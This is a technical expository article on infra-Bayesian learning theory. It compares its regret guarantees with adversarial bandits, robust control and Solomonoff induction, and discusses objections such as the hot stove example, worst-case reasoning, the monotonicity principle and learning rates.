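Low regret under the first law still leaves room for many mistakes. It keeps the agent's average loss down to about 6.67, and the observations account for 6.08 of that. The difference, 0.59, is the largest share of turns on which the agent can choose Y in the long run. More detailed laws reduce it:

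| Positions that the law fixes at 0 | Highest loss per turn if the agent always chooses X | Largest long-run share of turns on Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | no limit |
| Multiples of 4 | 7.50 | no limit |
| Multiples of 4 and 9 | 6.67 | 59% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 and 25 | 6.40 | 32% |
| Multiples of 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 6.27 | 19% |

An agent whose class contained every law of this kind would choose Y on a share of turns that shrinks toward zero, even though none of its laws describes the whole sequence. Such a class is learnable. Matolcsi reported a theorem by Kosoy that the class of all laws with finitely many hidden states is also learnable, as long as the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. A classical learner with the corresponding class of finite-state environments has no such guarantee.

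Matolcsi's main hope for infra-Bayesian learning was that a fairly small class of laws might approximate every environment an agent is likely to meet, and do so closely enough to rule out serious failures. Nobody has shown that a realistic class does this. Matolcsi judged the general guarantees available in 2023 "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

### Adversarial bandits

Matolcsi compares infra-Bayesianism with learners that assume one of their hypotheses is true. Older methods also relax that assumption, but Appel and Kosoy argue that each has major limitations. The limitations are real, but one of these methods does better than infra-Bayesianism on Matolcsi's own examples.

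In an adversarial bandit problem, the losses may change in any way from turn to turn, even in response to the agent's past actions. The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by taking the best single action in hindsight on every turn, while the environment made the same choices. Known algorithms keep this regret roughly proportional to $\sqrt{|A|N}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $N$ is the number of turns.

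In Matolcsi's examples, the loss from choosing X is always exactly 1 lower than the loss from choosing Y, so this regret is the number of times the agent chooses Y. The share of turns on which an adversarial bandit algorithm chooses Y therefore tends to zero, whether the observations alternate, follow the square-free numbers or have no pattern. The algorithm does this without any law about the sequence, whereas the infra-Bayesian guarantee in the table depends on having laws with enough detail.

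The weakness of this method is its assumption that the environment would have "made the same choices". Kosoy calls the goal "modest" because it covers only what a different action would have achieved on that turn. Suppose an agent repeatedly meets a partner, and each of them can cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The partner begins by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 5 on the first turn and 1 on each turn after that. On those later turns the partner defects, so cooperating would have earned 0 and the agent has nothing to regret by this measure. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the partner would have too, and the agent would have earned 3 a turn.

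A law can specify that the partner cooperates whenever the agent cooperated on the turn before, and may do anything otherwise. The law's value is about 3 a turn, so a learner whose hypothesis class includes the law must eventually do about that well.

Researchers have extended the adversarial approach to problems in which each trial has several steps, but Appel and Kosoy point out that learning these problems in a reasonable time is often impossible. In one known family of problems, regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. Regret against the value of a law avoids this result because the agent only has to match what someone who knew the law could guarantee, which may be much less than someone with perfect hindsight could have earned.

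### Approximate models and robust control

Another approach is to accept that every hypothesis is wrong and add a penalty to the regret bound, proportional to the number of turns and to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If the distance is small, the guarantee is still useful. But for the sequence 010101... the nearest bandit is a fair coin, whose prediction is off by one half on every turn, so the penalty removes most of the guarantee. Appel and Kosoy add that the approximation usually has to be good in every state of the environment, while realistic approximations tend to fail in some of them.

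The robust Markov decision process is the model closest to infra-Bayesian learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, and the probabilities of moving between them depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In the robust version, an adversary like infra-Bayesianism's Murphy chooses these probabilities from a given set at each step.

Most research on learning in robust processes is meant for engineers who train an agent in a simulation and then release it into a world that may differ from the simulation by a limited amount. Each set therefore usually contains all the distributions within some distance of the simulated one, and the agent learns by interacting with the simulation. This requires an accurate simulation that the agent can learn. Appel and Kosoy want the agent to learn directly from the real world and find out which constraints hold there.

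Appel and Kosoy cite one earlier paper in which an agent learns from the actual robust process, but each set in that paper contains either a single distribution or a range that the agent already knows. A robust process is also equivalent to a game against Murphy, and researchers had already proved regret bounds for learning such games. Appel and Kosoy treat both settings as special cases of their framework. They mainly add generality to robust control, because their laws can take many more forms.

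### Solomonoff induction and the even bits

Could Solomonoff induction, the most powerful Bayesian predictor, learn the rule in Kosoy's bit sequence, where only the even bits are predictable? Solomonoff induction considers every program that could generate the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists usually treat it as the ideal.

Solomonoff proved that the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the true probabilities if those probabilities are computable. The theorem doesn't apply if a sequence contains unpredictable bits from an uncomputable source. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied that case in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), using a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, a rule they said any child would soon notice.

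The answer depends on a technical detail. Some programs stop or get stuck without producing another bit, so the probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1. Let $M(x)$ be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$. The normalized predictor removes the gap by scaling up the rest:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

Normalizing probabilities of 0.5 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1 gives 0.625 and 0.375. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule fixes some of the bits, the normalized predictor's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at those positions, whatever the other bits are. Without normalization, this can fail even when the rule only repeats earlier bits. The result surprised them because earlier theorems about Solomonoff induction had not depended on normalization.

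This weakens the claim that a Bayesian learner can't pick up partial regularities. Matolcsi still thought it shouldn't take a hard theorem to show that a universal learner can notice that every second bit is 0. In infra-Bayesianism, that regularity is one of the hypotheses.

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is random. For example, each even bit might be 0 with 80% probability, independently of everything else. Matolcsi guessed in 2023 that the predictor would learn this too, but nobody had proved it. Lattimore and colleagues also asked how fast the predictor learns, and in particular whether its errors on the selected bits always have a finite sum.

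Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, answered the question about speed. Even for repeated bits, the sum of the errors can be infinite, though it grows very slowly. If each error is first raised to a fixed power greater than 1, the sum is always finite. Their upper bound is exponential in the length of the program that describes the rule, so it allows a great many errors when the rule is complicated. They also found that the 2011 theorem relies on a privately communicated result, for which they could find no published proof. Their argument uses a different method and covers most of the same rules.

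In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) answered the question about random rules, but only for a modified predictor. It is still open for the ordinary one. The modified predictor's hypotheses are programs that can query a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that use the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This lets the predictor consider hypotheses that refer to its own forecasts.

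Kusum's argument depends on one such hypothesis. Suppose that a rule sets lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1, and that these limits may depend on the bits so far. The hypothesis copies the predictor's own forecast whenever it lies within the limits, and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. If the rule is true, the hypothesis predicts better than the predictor whenever the forecast is outside the limits. But a Bayesian predictor can't do much worse in total than any hypothesis in its class, so its forecasts can't stray outside very often. If $d_t$ is the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the permitted range, then

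$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about $35(K+C)$.

An interval of probabilities for the next bit is a credal set, so such a rule is a law for an agent that only watches. Of the rival guarantees, Kusum's comes closest to the infra-Bayesian one. It holds for every data source that obeys the rule, computable or not, and comes from a single Bayesian mixture. Kusum also credits an earlier paper by Kosoy, which treated incomplete models as convex sets of distributions and built a forecaster that learns any of them from a countable family. Kusum goes further by showing that a version of Solomonoff induction can do this too, with an explicit limit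 on its errors.

These theorems are all about prediction. An agent that acts must also learn what its actions do, and it may give up reward to test hypotheses that predict large future rewards. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that maximizes expected reward with a Solomonoff prior would learn to always choose X, even when its actions had no effect on the observations. The question only makes sense if the prior excludes traps, and Matolcsi did not know a natural way to exclude them.

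### How much of the theory is new?

Appel and Kosoy started from imprecise probability, a field with "a long pedigree", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Kosoy considers the link with reinforcement learning new, along with the theory's application to other problems, such as those involving predictors.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of Solomonoff induction and later helped to mentor Kusum's project, came across the older field of imprecise probability by accident. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth (2025) describes spending months developing a new kind of integral to evaluate the prospects of an agent whose probabilities add up to less than 1, as they do in Solomonoff's theory. For nonnegative rewards that include 0, it turned out to be the Choquet integral, a standard tool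 of the older field.

If a predictor gives probability 0.5 to the next bit being 0 and 0.3 to it being 1, as in the example above, the remaining 0.2 could go to either. The probability of a 0 can then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and this range is a credal set. For an agent that earns 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, the Choquet integral is 0.5, the lowest value in the range. The result is as if Murphy assigned the missing 0.2, and Wyeth borrows the name for this.

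On this reading, worst-case evaluation over a set of distributions was already implicit in the mathematics of Solomonoff induction. Wyeth interprets the missing probability as a failure to predict, not as a chance that the world will end. This would also explain why normalization helps with selected bits. If a program has stopped predicting, it makes sense to give its share to the programs that are still predicting. Wyeth had never heard another sensible high-level explanation of the 2011 result.

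Wyeth arrived at much the same basic objects as infra-Bayesianism while working on a different problem, which is good evidence that those objects are not new. This evidence has less bearing on the theorems about learning, because the Choquet integral gives the value of a course of action under one incomplete description of the world but gives an agent no way to find out which description is true. Wyeth also admitted not understanding Kosoy's framework very well, and saw no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic under uncertainty.

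### Does a learner need to simulate its world?

Vinayak Pathak, a reader of Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, doubted this and gave the example of two functions that are infeasible to compute but easy to tell apart. Pathak argued more generally that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class of hypotheses as a whole, not on how hard each one is to compute.

Adversarial bandits also give Pathak some support. Their algorithms keep a running score for each action and never simulate the environment, yet their guarantee holds however complex the environment is. An agent can therefore sometimes learn something useful about a world it cannot simulate. Being unable to simulate the world becomes an obstacle when actions have lasting consequences, because the agent then needs some model of what would have happened if it had acted differently, and a law gives it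 a partial one.

Pathak had also expected credal sets to play a different role in the theory. A credal set could describe the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. If $R(\pi,e)$ is the ordinary regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, and $C$ is a set of probability distributions over environments, the agent could try to minimize

$$\max_{\zeta\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\zeta}\,[R(\pi,e)].$$

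When $C$ contains a single distribution, this measure is the average regret that a Bayesian would minimize, and when $C$ contains every distribution, it is the regret in the worst environment. Pathak asked what was known about the measure.

Pathak's measure of regret sets a harder standard than infra-Bayesian regret, because it compares the agent with someone who knows the exact environment. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the only rule it can learn is that the even bits are 0. Someone who knew the whole sequence would guess every bit correctly. No learner can do that for all possible sequences, so the agent's regret by Pathak's measure never disappears if $C$ allows them all. Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with someone who knows only that rule, and the agent can match that person once it has learned the rule.

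## Where do the guarantees give out, and is worst-case reasoning to blame?

An infra-Bayesian guarantee is an upper limit on the agent's total loss. If things go much better than any law in the agent's class can explain, the limit is far above what the agent loses and no longer restricts what the agent does. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi illustrated this with a story about a hot stove.

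The agent in the story has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, as it expects in a world run by an evil deity, Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent takes this for a trick to lure it to the stove and stays away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy can't have arranged them just to cause a burn. None of the agent's laws explains such kindness, and it has no plan for this situation, so it celebrates by touching the stove.

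This can happen because of how the theory defines regret. Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's loss, and everything else that happens adds between 0 and 10 a turn. The agent's only law is that touching the stove always causes a burn and the rest may be anything. The best policy is never to touch the stove, and Murphy can still make the agent lose 10 a turn.

Now suppose an agent touches the stove whenever its other losses so far have averaged less than 8 a turn. Murphy never triggers this, because it would have to give up more than 2 a turn on average to gain at most 1 a turn from the burns. The agent's worst-case loss is still 10 a turn, so its regret is zero. But if the real world is milder than Murphy and the other losses are only 5 a turn, the agent touches the stove forever. It loses 6 a turn when it could lose 5, and the guarantee still holds because 6 is less than 10.

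A more informative law would prevent this. If the class also contains the law "the stove burns, and everything else causes a loss of at most 5 a turn", Murphy can impose the full 5 on top of the burns. The agent then has a regret of 1 a turn under that law, so a successful learner can't behave this way. As with the square-free sequence, a looser law permits more mistakes. If the limit were 5.2, the agent could touch the stove on up to 20% of turns and still have low regret. With a limit of 6 or more, it could touch the stove on every turn.

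Matolcsi called the story "somewhat unfair" because the problem arises only when the agent's laws leave enough good fortune unexplained. Matolcsi was still unsure what class of laws could explain every good event closely enough.

Even when the agent knows a useful law, the guarantee covers its total loss and not any particular action. In *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, from April 2023, Matolcsi considers an agent that guesses each bit of the square-free sequence, in which every fourth bit is 0. An agent with low regret under the law "every fourth bit is 0" must get at least a quarter of its guesses right in the long run. An agent that always guesses 1 meets this bound, with about 61% right, even though it gets every fourth bit wrong. Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns those bits. He reports that Kosoy sees particular actions as only a means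 to overall success, which is what matters to her. A commenter added that a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess.

### A law about average losses

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of was to add laws under which the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most $c$ per turn, for many values of $c$. An agent with these laws could learn that the world is fairly safe without learning why. However, the averaging period is hard to specify.

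One option is a law that requires a minimum number of good observations in each fixed period, such as at least 35 in every 100 turns. If good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, like the coin flips in Gelb's example, a bad run will eventually last more than 100 turns and break the law. The same happens with any other fixed period. The agent is then left without a law that explains its good fortune, even if half of its observations are good.

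The other option is to limit the total loss over the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount factor $\gamma$. Such a law would have to mention $\gamma$, and the definition of learnability doesn't allow this. It requires regret to tend to zero under a law that stays the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Matolcsi shows what could go wrong with the law "the stove burns you at most

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

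times, and after that it turns things to gold". An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective lifetime of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns, so it would have to spend half its life burning its hand to test this. If it runs the test and the law is false, it has wasted half its life. If it doesn't and the law is true, it misses a fortune. With a fixed limit of 10,000 burns the test would take up a smaller and smaller share of a longer life, and the class could be learnable.

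Matolcsi saw no third way to write the law. Without one, the agent needs a large set of detailed laws to account for its good luck, and Matolcsi doubted that theory could help much to determine which set is realistic. A more hopeful commenter thought it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and practical to compute with, and cited as evidence that deep learning does well in many domains with simple algorithms.

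### Is it a mistake to touch the stove?

The same commenter thought Matolcsi had misread the agent's behavior. The agent touches the stove to explore, the commenter argued, because touching it is sometimes good under some hypotheses, and an agent that never tests such hypotheses can't learn. The commenter compared this to people's experiments with chemicals, which may once have looked just as foolish but led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that the agent in the story has finished exploring, since the stove has already burned its hand many times, and that it would be strange if a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent will stay away from the stove.

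The regret bound permits an agent to touch the stove occasionally, but also to touch it on every turn for the rest of its life. Exploration can explain only the occasional touches, since a good learner explores less and less often.

The commenter conceded that low regret doesn't rule this out, but argued that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm would occasionally pick a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

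This defense depends on which best policy the algorithm follows, because a law can have several. In the example above, never touching the stove and touching it only after good fortune do equally well against Murphy, since Murphy never allows good fortune. The commenter therefore proposed a stronger requirement, called robust optimality. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are best when the law includes a little random noise, as the noise shrinks to zero. With noise, good fortune sometimes happens, so touching the stove afterwards does worse than leaving it alone, and only the policy of never touching it is robustly optimal. A learner that had to converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law would have low regret and would also leave the stove alone.

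The commenter then found a flaw in this. An environment can satisfy both a law and a stricter version of it, and in general no policy is best for both. A weaker requirement is that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for some stricter version of each true law, but this may permit the unwanted behavior again. In the commenter's example, the agent sees either $p$, which carries no loss, or $q$, which carries a loss of 1. Action $a$ adds no loss and action $b$ adds 0.1. Under a law that allows anything to happen, the only robustly optimal policy is always to choose $a$. But under a stricter law, choosing $b$ after seeing $p$ might lead to another $p$, while choosing $a$ would lead to $q$. The agent should then accept the loss of 0.1, although $b$ looks like a pure waste.

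This problem goes away if the agent knows that its actions don't affect what it observes, but to express that knowledge, the theory would need a Murphy who can't see everything. The commenter guessed that the requirement would be consistent only if the agent could also randomize in secret, which would spoil at least some of the theory's treatment of problems where someone predicts the agent's choice. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit. The exchange ended without a requirement that permits rare exploration but rules out an agent that touches the stove forever.

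### Promises in Morse code

Pessimism is part of the problem in the stove example, since the agent goes wrong when the world is better than it expects. Ordinary Bayesian agents also fail in Matolcsi's next example, even if they follow the best possible policy for their prior.

Action X again has a loss of 0, Y has a loss of 1, and each observation of a 1 adds a loss of 10. The agent's actions don't affect the observations, but the agent isn't sure of this. After a while, the observations spell out a Morse code message promising 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent chooses Y until turn 1,000. The agent obeys, but the promised 0s don't come. A new message apologizes for the lie and makes a similar promise for turn 10,000, and so on.

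A Bayesian agent can fall for this repeatedly if its prior favors hypotheses in which the messages are true and gives very little weight to any other explanation of Morse code. Suppose that at turn $t$ the agent thinks the latest message is at least 50% likely to be true, and that the reward is due at turn $10t$. Accepting a loss of 1 now in order to avoid a loss of 10 later is worthwhile as long as

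$$\tfrac12\cdot 10\cdot\gamma^{9t} > 1, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad t < \frac{\ln 5}{9(1-\gamma)}.$$

The agent therefore chooses Y for about the first 18% of its effective lifetime, and this share doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of turns. The hypothesis class can be learnable, but it doesn't include an environment that keeps sending false messages.

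An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake for a slightly different reason. If Murphy were free to choose the bits, it would show 1s rather than send messages. Suppose that, among the laws with much weight in the prior, every one that forces Murphy to send messages also forces it to keep its promises. The agent then concludes that one of these laws must hold, and chooses Y.

Both versions need a contrived prior. Matolcsi thought a prior favoring simple laws might solve the problem, but that a simplicity prior might also solve it for Bayesians. The problem comes from which hypotheses the prior favors, and worst-case reasoning doesn't cause or solve it.

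### Deciding by the worst case

One reader of Appel and Kosoy's introduction objected to worst-case reasoning in general. The reader argued that in the worst case a person might have a stroke and die within seconds, but nobody chooses how to live based on that case. The reader added that an agent doesn't know the real worst case if its hypotheses leave out some possibilities.

The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each law, and has a prior over many laws, so it doesn't prepare for the worst thing imaginable. One of these laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly. This answers the objection about strokes, but only for dangers that some law in the class describes. The hot stove causes trouble because no law in the class accounts for the good weather.

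Another reader asked about an agent that is gambling on slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. It seems sensible for the agent to ignore the meteor and choose the best machine. Appel answered that it does something close to that. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to a law under which the machines work normally and 5% to a law under which anything may happen. Under the second law Murphy sends the meteor whatever the agent does, so every choice is worth 0. If one machine is worth 0.6 under the first law and another is worth 0.4, their overall values are

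$$0.95\times 0.6 + 0.05\times 0 = 0.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\times 0.4 + 0.05\times 0 = 0.38.$$

The agent picks the same machine as it would if the meteor were impossible. A meteor that brought eternal bliss whatever the agent did wouldn't affect the choice either.

The reader pointed out that some actions, such as a tearful goodbye, might still have value if the meteor is coming, and asked whether the agent would then spend all its time on goodbyes. Appel replied that this depends on how the agent represents its uncertainty. If a goodbye is worth 0.1 when the meteor strikes, the 5% probability of a strike reduces its expected value to 0.005. The agent won't give up much gambling for that, but it may still make a quick call to its parents. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor will come, Murphy always sends it, and the agent does spend all its time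 on goodbyes.

The same danger can therefore have little effect on the agent's behavior or dominate it, depending on whether the designer models it as a separate law with a small probability or as a possibility that every law allows. The designer has to choose correctly for each danger, and the worst-case rule doesn't help with that choice.

After Kosoy's 2021 interview on AXRP, someone summarizing the theory for a newsletter asked whether it needed the worst case at all. It seemed possible to get the same results from the best case, with suitable changes elsewhere. The summarizer also doubted that worst-case reasoning was a good model of caution. Suppose someone else chooses the odd-numbered bits of a sequence and seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1, but an agent with Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

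Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning produces the theory's guarantee and that best-case reasoning offers nothing comparable. Kosoy said that another well-known rule, minimizing the largest possible regret, reduces to the worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on what the agent wants. Kosoy also thought that infradistributions were a fairly general way to represent caution. The summarizer wasn't fully convinced, because a hypothesis should describe the world, and the agent's caution seems to be a separate matter.

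### States that are worse than chaos

In May 2023 Roger Dearnaley, who was interested in using the theory for AI systems that learn human values, defended pessimism on other grounds. Dearnaley argued that mistakes about the world usually make plans turn out worse than expected. Most everyday surroundings have also been heavily optimized, so random changes tend to harm them, as they would a human body or a city. Dearnaley saw Murphy as a formal version of this tendency towards disorder.

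On this view, Murphy should make things no worse than complete disorder, but some states are worse than that. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average. Someone who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0%, and would do better by guessing on some questions. Similarly, a minefield is worse than a wasteland, so meteorites that set off some of the mines would improve it. Dearnaley worried that a powerful AI system would have exactly the wrong instincts in such states, where sabotage is likely to help.

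Dearnaley's solution was to give complete disorder a value of zero and let Murphy push every outcome towards zero, from above or below. Dearnaley didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs, but it would weaken the guarantee. If an action might lead to a value of −1 or −5, this milder Murphy would choose −1, so an agent counting on −1 could get −5. The original theory already partly addresses the problem, because an agent can learn a law under which sabotage improves a particular situation, just as it can learn that strokes are rare.

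A commenter raised a different problem for learning human values. The values that make an agent behave well depend on how it makes decisions. If it reasons from the worst case, these values may look strange to people, who would then find it hard to check whether the agent had learned the right ones.

### The monotonicity principle

A disturbing consequence of pessimism first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. Such an agent's preferences depend on which computations are running anywhere in the universe, possibly including people's thoughts and feelings. In its original form, infra-Bayesian physicalism implies the monotonicity principle, which requires the agent to act as if no event had negative value, so it can value happiness but can't treat the creation of suffering as bad in itself.

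In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself and requires only the modest moral assumption that harm to exact copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. Matolcsi's example was a computer simulation of someone being tortured. Running it on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad as running it on one, especially since a single computer that double-checks each step is in effect running the simulation twice.

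Suppose, then, that an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, including the insides of quarks, so it assumes that they already contain vast numbers of copies of this person suffering in exactly this way. If the badness of $n$ copies is $\sqrt n$, one more copy adds

$$\sqrt{n+1}-\sqrt n \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

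The first copy adds 1, but after a trillion copies the next one adds only 0.0000005. Hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream would be good, so the agent assumes there are none. The ice cream therefore keeps its full value, and the agent accepts the offer.

Other theories also have problems in a universe large enough to contain copies of everything. But a Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, and can still prefer to avoid the torture. The infra-Bayesian agent treats them differently because torture is bad and ice cream is good. If every copy counted in full, the argument would fail, but physicalism would need reworking, since it assumes that a repeated experience counts only once.

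Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because doing so gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent starts to describe the world in finer detail. Kosoy conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but didn't know whether they were necessary.

This limits Matolcsi's conclusion. An infra-Bayesian agent can have laws that restrict what exists out of sight, and then it doesn't have to accept the offer. But it can't easily learn those laws from experience. An agent that expects its chair to be broken can look at the chair and find it intact, but it can't look everywhere a computation might be hidden.

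About a year after publishing infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021, Kosoy called its conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and admitted that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. One option was to accept the principle, on the reasoning that an agent might create little suffering anyway, because doing so would mean giving up a chance to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly opposed this reasoning. Kosoy stressed that the theory's philosophical assumptions were directions for research, and that nobody should build a powerful AI system on them yet.

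Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) presents a version without the principle, though Ogren credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The theory starts with a set $\Gamma$, whose members each assign a result to every computation under consideration. The physical world is compatible with some subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the same result for a computation, the computation is running somewhere. If they give different results, nothing in the world depends on the exact result, so the computation isn't fully running. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means more computations are running.

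A rule called a bridge transform turns the agent's beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about $\alpha$. If the original rule allows some $\alpha$, it also allows every smaller subset that still contains the correct results. Smaller subsets mean more computations are running, so Murphy can always choose a world in which every computation is running, including the terrible ones. The agent then has no reason to prevent them, because they are already running. The new rule starts from only the largest subsets, in which the fewest computations are running, so it can produce hypotheses in which a particular program isn't running. This gives the agent a reason to keep that program from running. The new rule also lets a selfish agent with several running copies have a wider range of preferences. Under the old rule, Kosoy had considered only selfish agents that cared about their best-off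 copy.

The new rule has a drawback that Ogren illustrates with a single computation whose result is either 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the result or how it relates to physics should consider it possible that the computation is running. The old rule allows this, but under the new one the agent concludes that the computation isn't running. If the agent then learns that the result is 1, it concludes under the new rule that the computation is running. Learning more has added a possibility that the agent had excluded, which can't happen under the old rule.

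Ogren considers monotonicity resolved and says the biggest remaining gap in physicalism is the lack of a learning theory. No one has yet defined regret for physicalist agents, so they have no regret bounds under either rule.

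## Can an infra-Bayesian agent be computed and run?

Theorems about infra-Bayesian learners come in three strengths. The weakest kind shows that a class of laws is learnable, which means that some learner's average regret per turn approaches zero. Kosoy's theorem about laws with finitely many hidden states is of this kind. A stronger kind gives a rate, such as regret that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ turns. Even with a good rate, a computer may not be able to choose the learner's actions in a reasonable time. The strongest kind shows that it can, by giving an efficient algorithm and proving that it works. Researchers now have good rates for several classes of laws, but efficient algorithms for only a few.

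Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret grows no faster than about $T^{1-\alpha}$, for a fixed $\alpha$ above zero. Without this requirement, a learner that needs $2^{100}$ steps of computation to learn from 100 observations could qualify. It could choose actions blindly for the first $2^{100}$ turns, and by then the computation would be short compared with the number of turns. Its average regret would still vanish eventually, but too slowly to be useful.

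### How fast regret can fall

In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved a rate for bandits whose laws are linear equations about the average outcome. One example is an agent that sets the traffic lights in a small city every day and earns more when drivers spend less time at red lights. The residents of one neighborhood make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A law fixes the expected total number of trips, which the agent has to learn, and Murphy chooses the split between beach and cinema.

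Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the observations so far. It picks the law with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats that law's best action until the average outcome rules out a large part of the set. The agent is therefore optimistic about which law holds, although it judges each law by its worst case. It has nothing to regret if the rewards are as good as the chosen law guarantees, and if they are worse, the outcomes are soon evidence against that law.

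Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over $T$ turns is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{T} + D_Z^2\,C\right).$$

Here $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the class of laws, $D_W$ is the number of equations in each law, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $R$ acts like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors. $S$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how sharply a law's equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. If they only graze its edge, $S$ is close to zero, and a tiny error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes the law allows. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound and may be infinite. If the laws are also clearly separated from one another, in a sense that Kosoy defines, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

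The restriction to equations is important, because many natural laws are inequalities, such as "the probability of a loss is at most 31%". Kosoy studied a family of laws that turn into inequalities as $S$ approaches zero. In that limit, every learner's regret grows at least as fast as

$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions of the action. With 5 dimensions this is $\sqrt{T}$, but with 101 it is $T^{0.98}$, which is hardly better than not learning at all.

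### A general theory of rates

Appel and Kosoy (2025) looked for one method that would give a rate for any class of laws. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). The coefficient is the value of a game in which the learner picks probabilities for its actions and an opponent picks the hypothesis. If the coefficient is small, the learner can ensure that on every turn it either has little regret or gains information.

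To use this idea, an algorithm needs forecasts of what each action will lead to. An ordinary hypothesis predicts one distribution, so the forecast should be close to it. A law allows a whole set of distributions, so Appel and Kosoy measure only how far the forecast lies outside the set. They write $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$ for their version of the coefficient, which is roughly the regret per turn that the learner may still face from laws whose sets lie within $\varepsilon$ of its forecasts. The regret of their algorithm under any law in the class $\mathcal{H}$ is at most

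$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

In this bound, $\beta$ limits the total error of the forecasts, $\alpha$ limits how much they overestimate the rewards in total, and $\delta$ is the probability that either limit fails.

The second limit is necessary because a forecast can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. Suppose the law is that an action earns at least 0.7 on average, and the action really earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the law, so the agent can't correct it using the law alone.

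Appel and Kosoy produce their forecasts with an imaginary betting market. Each law has a bettor who bets against the market's odds whenever they fall outside what the law allows. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market overestimates the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept violating a true law, that law's bettor would eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. For a finite class this gives

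$$\beta \le \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

With a million laws and a 1% chance of failure, the total error is at most about 19. So very little data is enough to sort through the laws, but the computer still has to track a million bettors.

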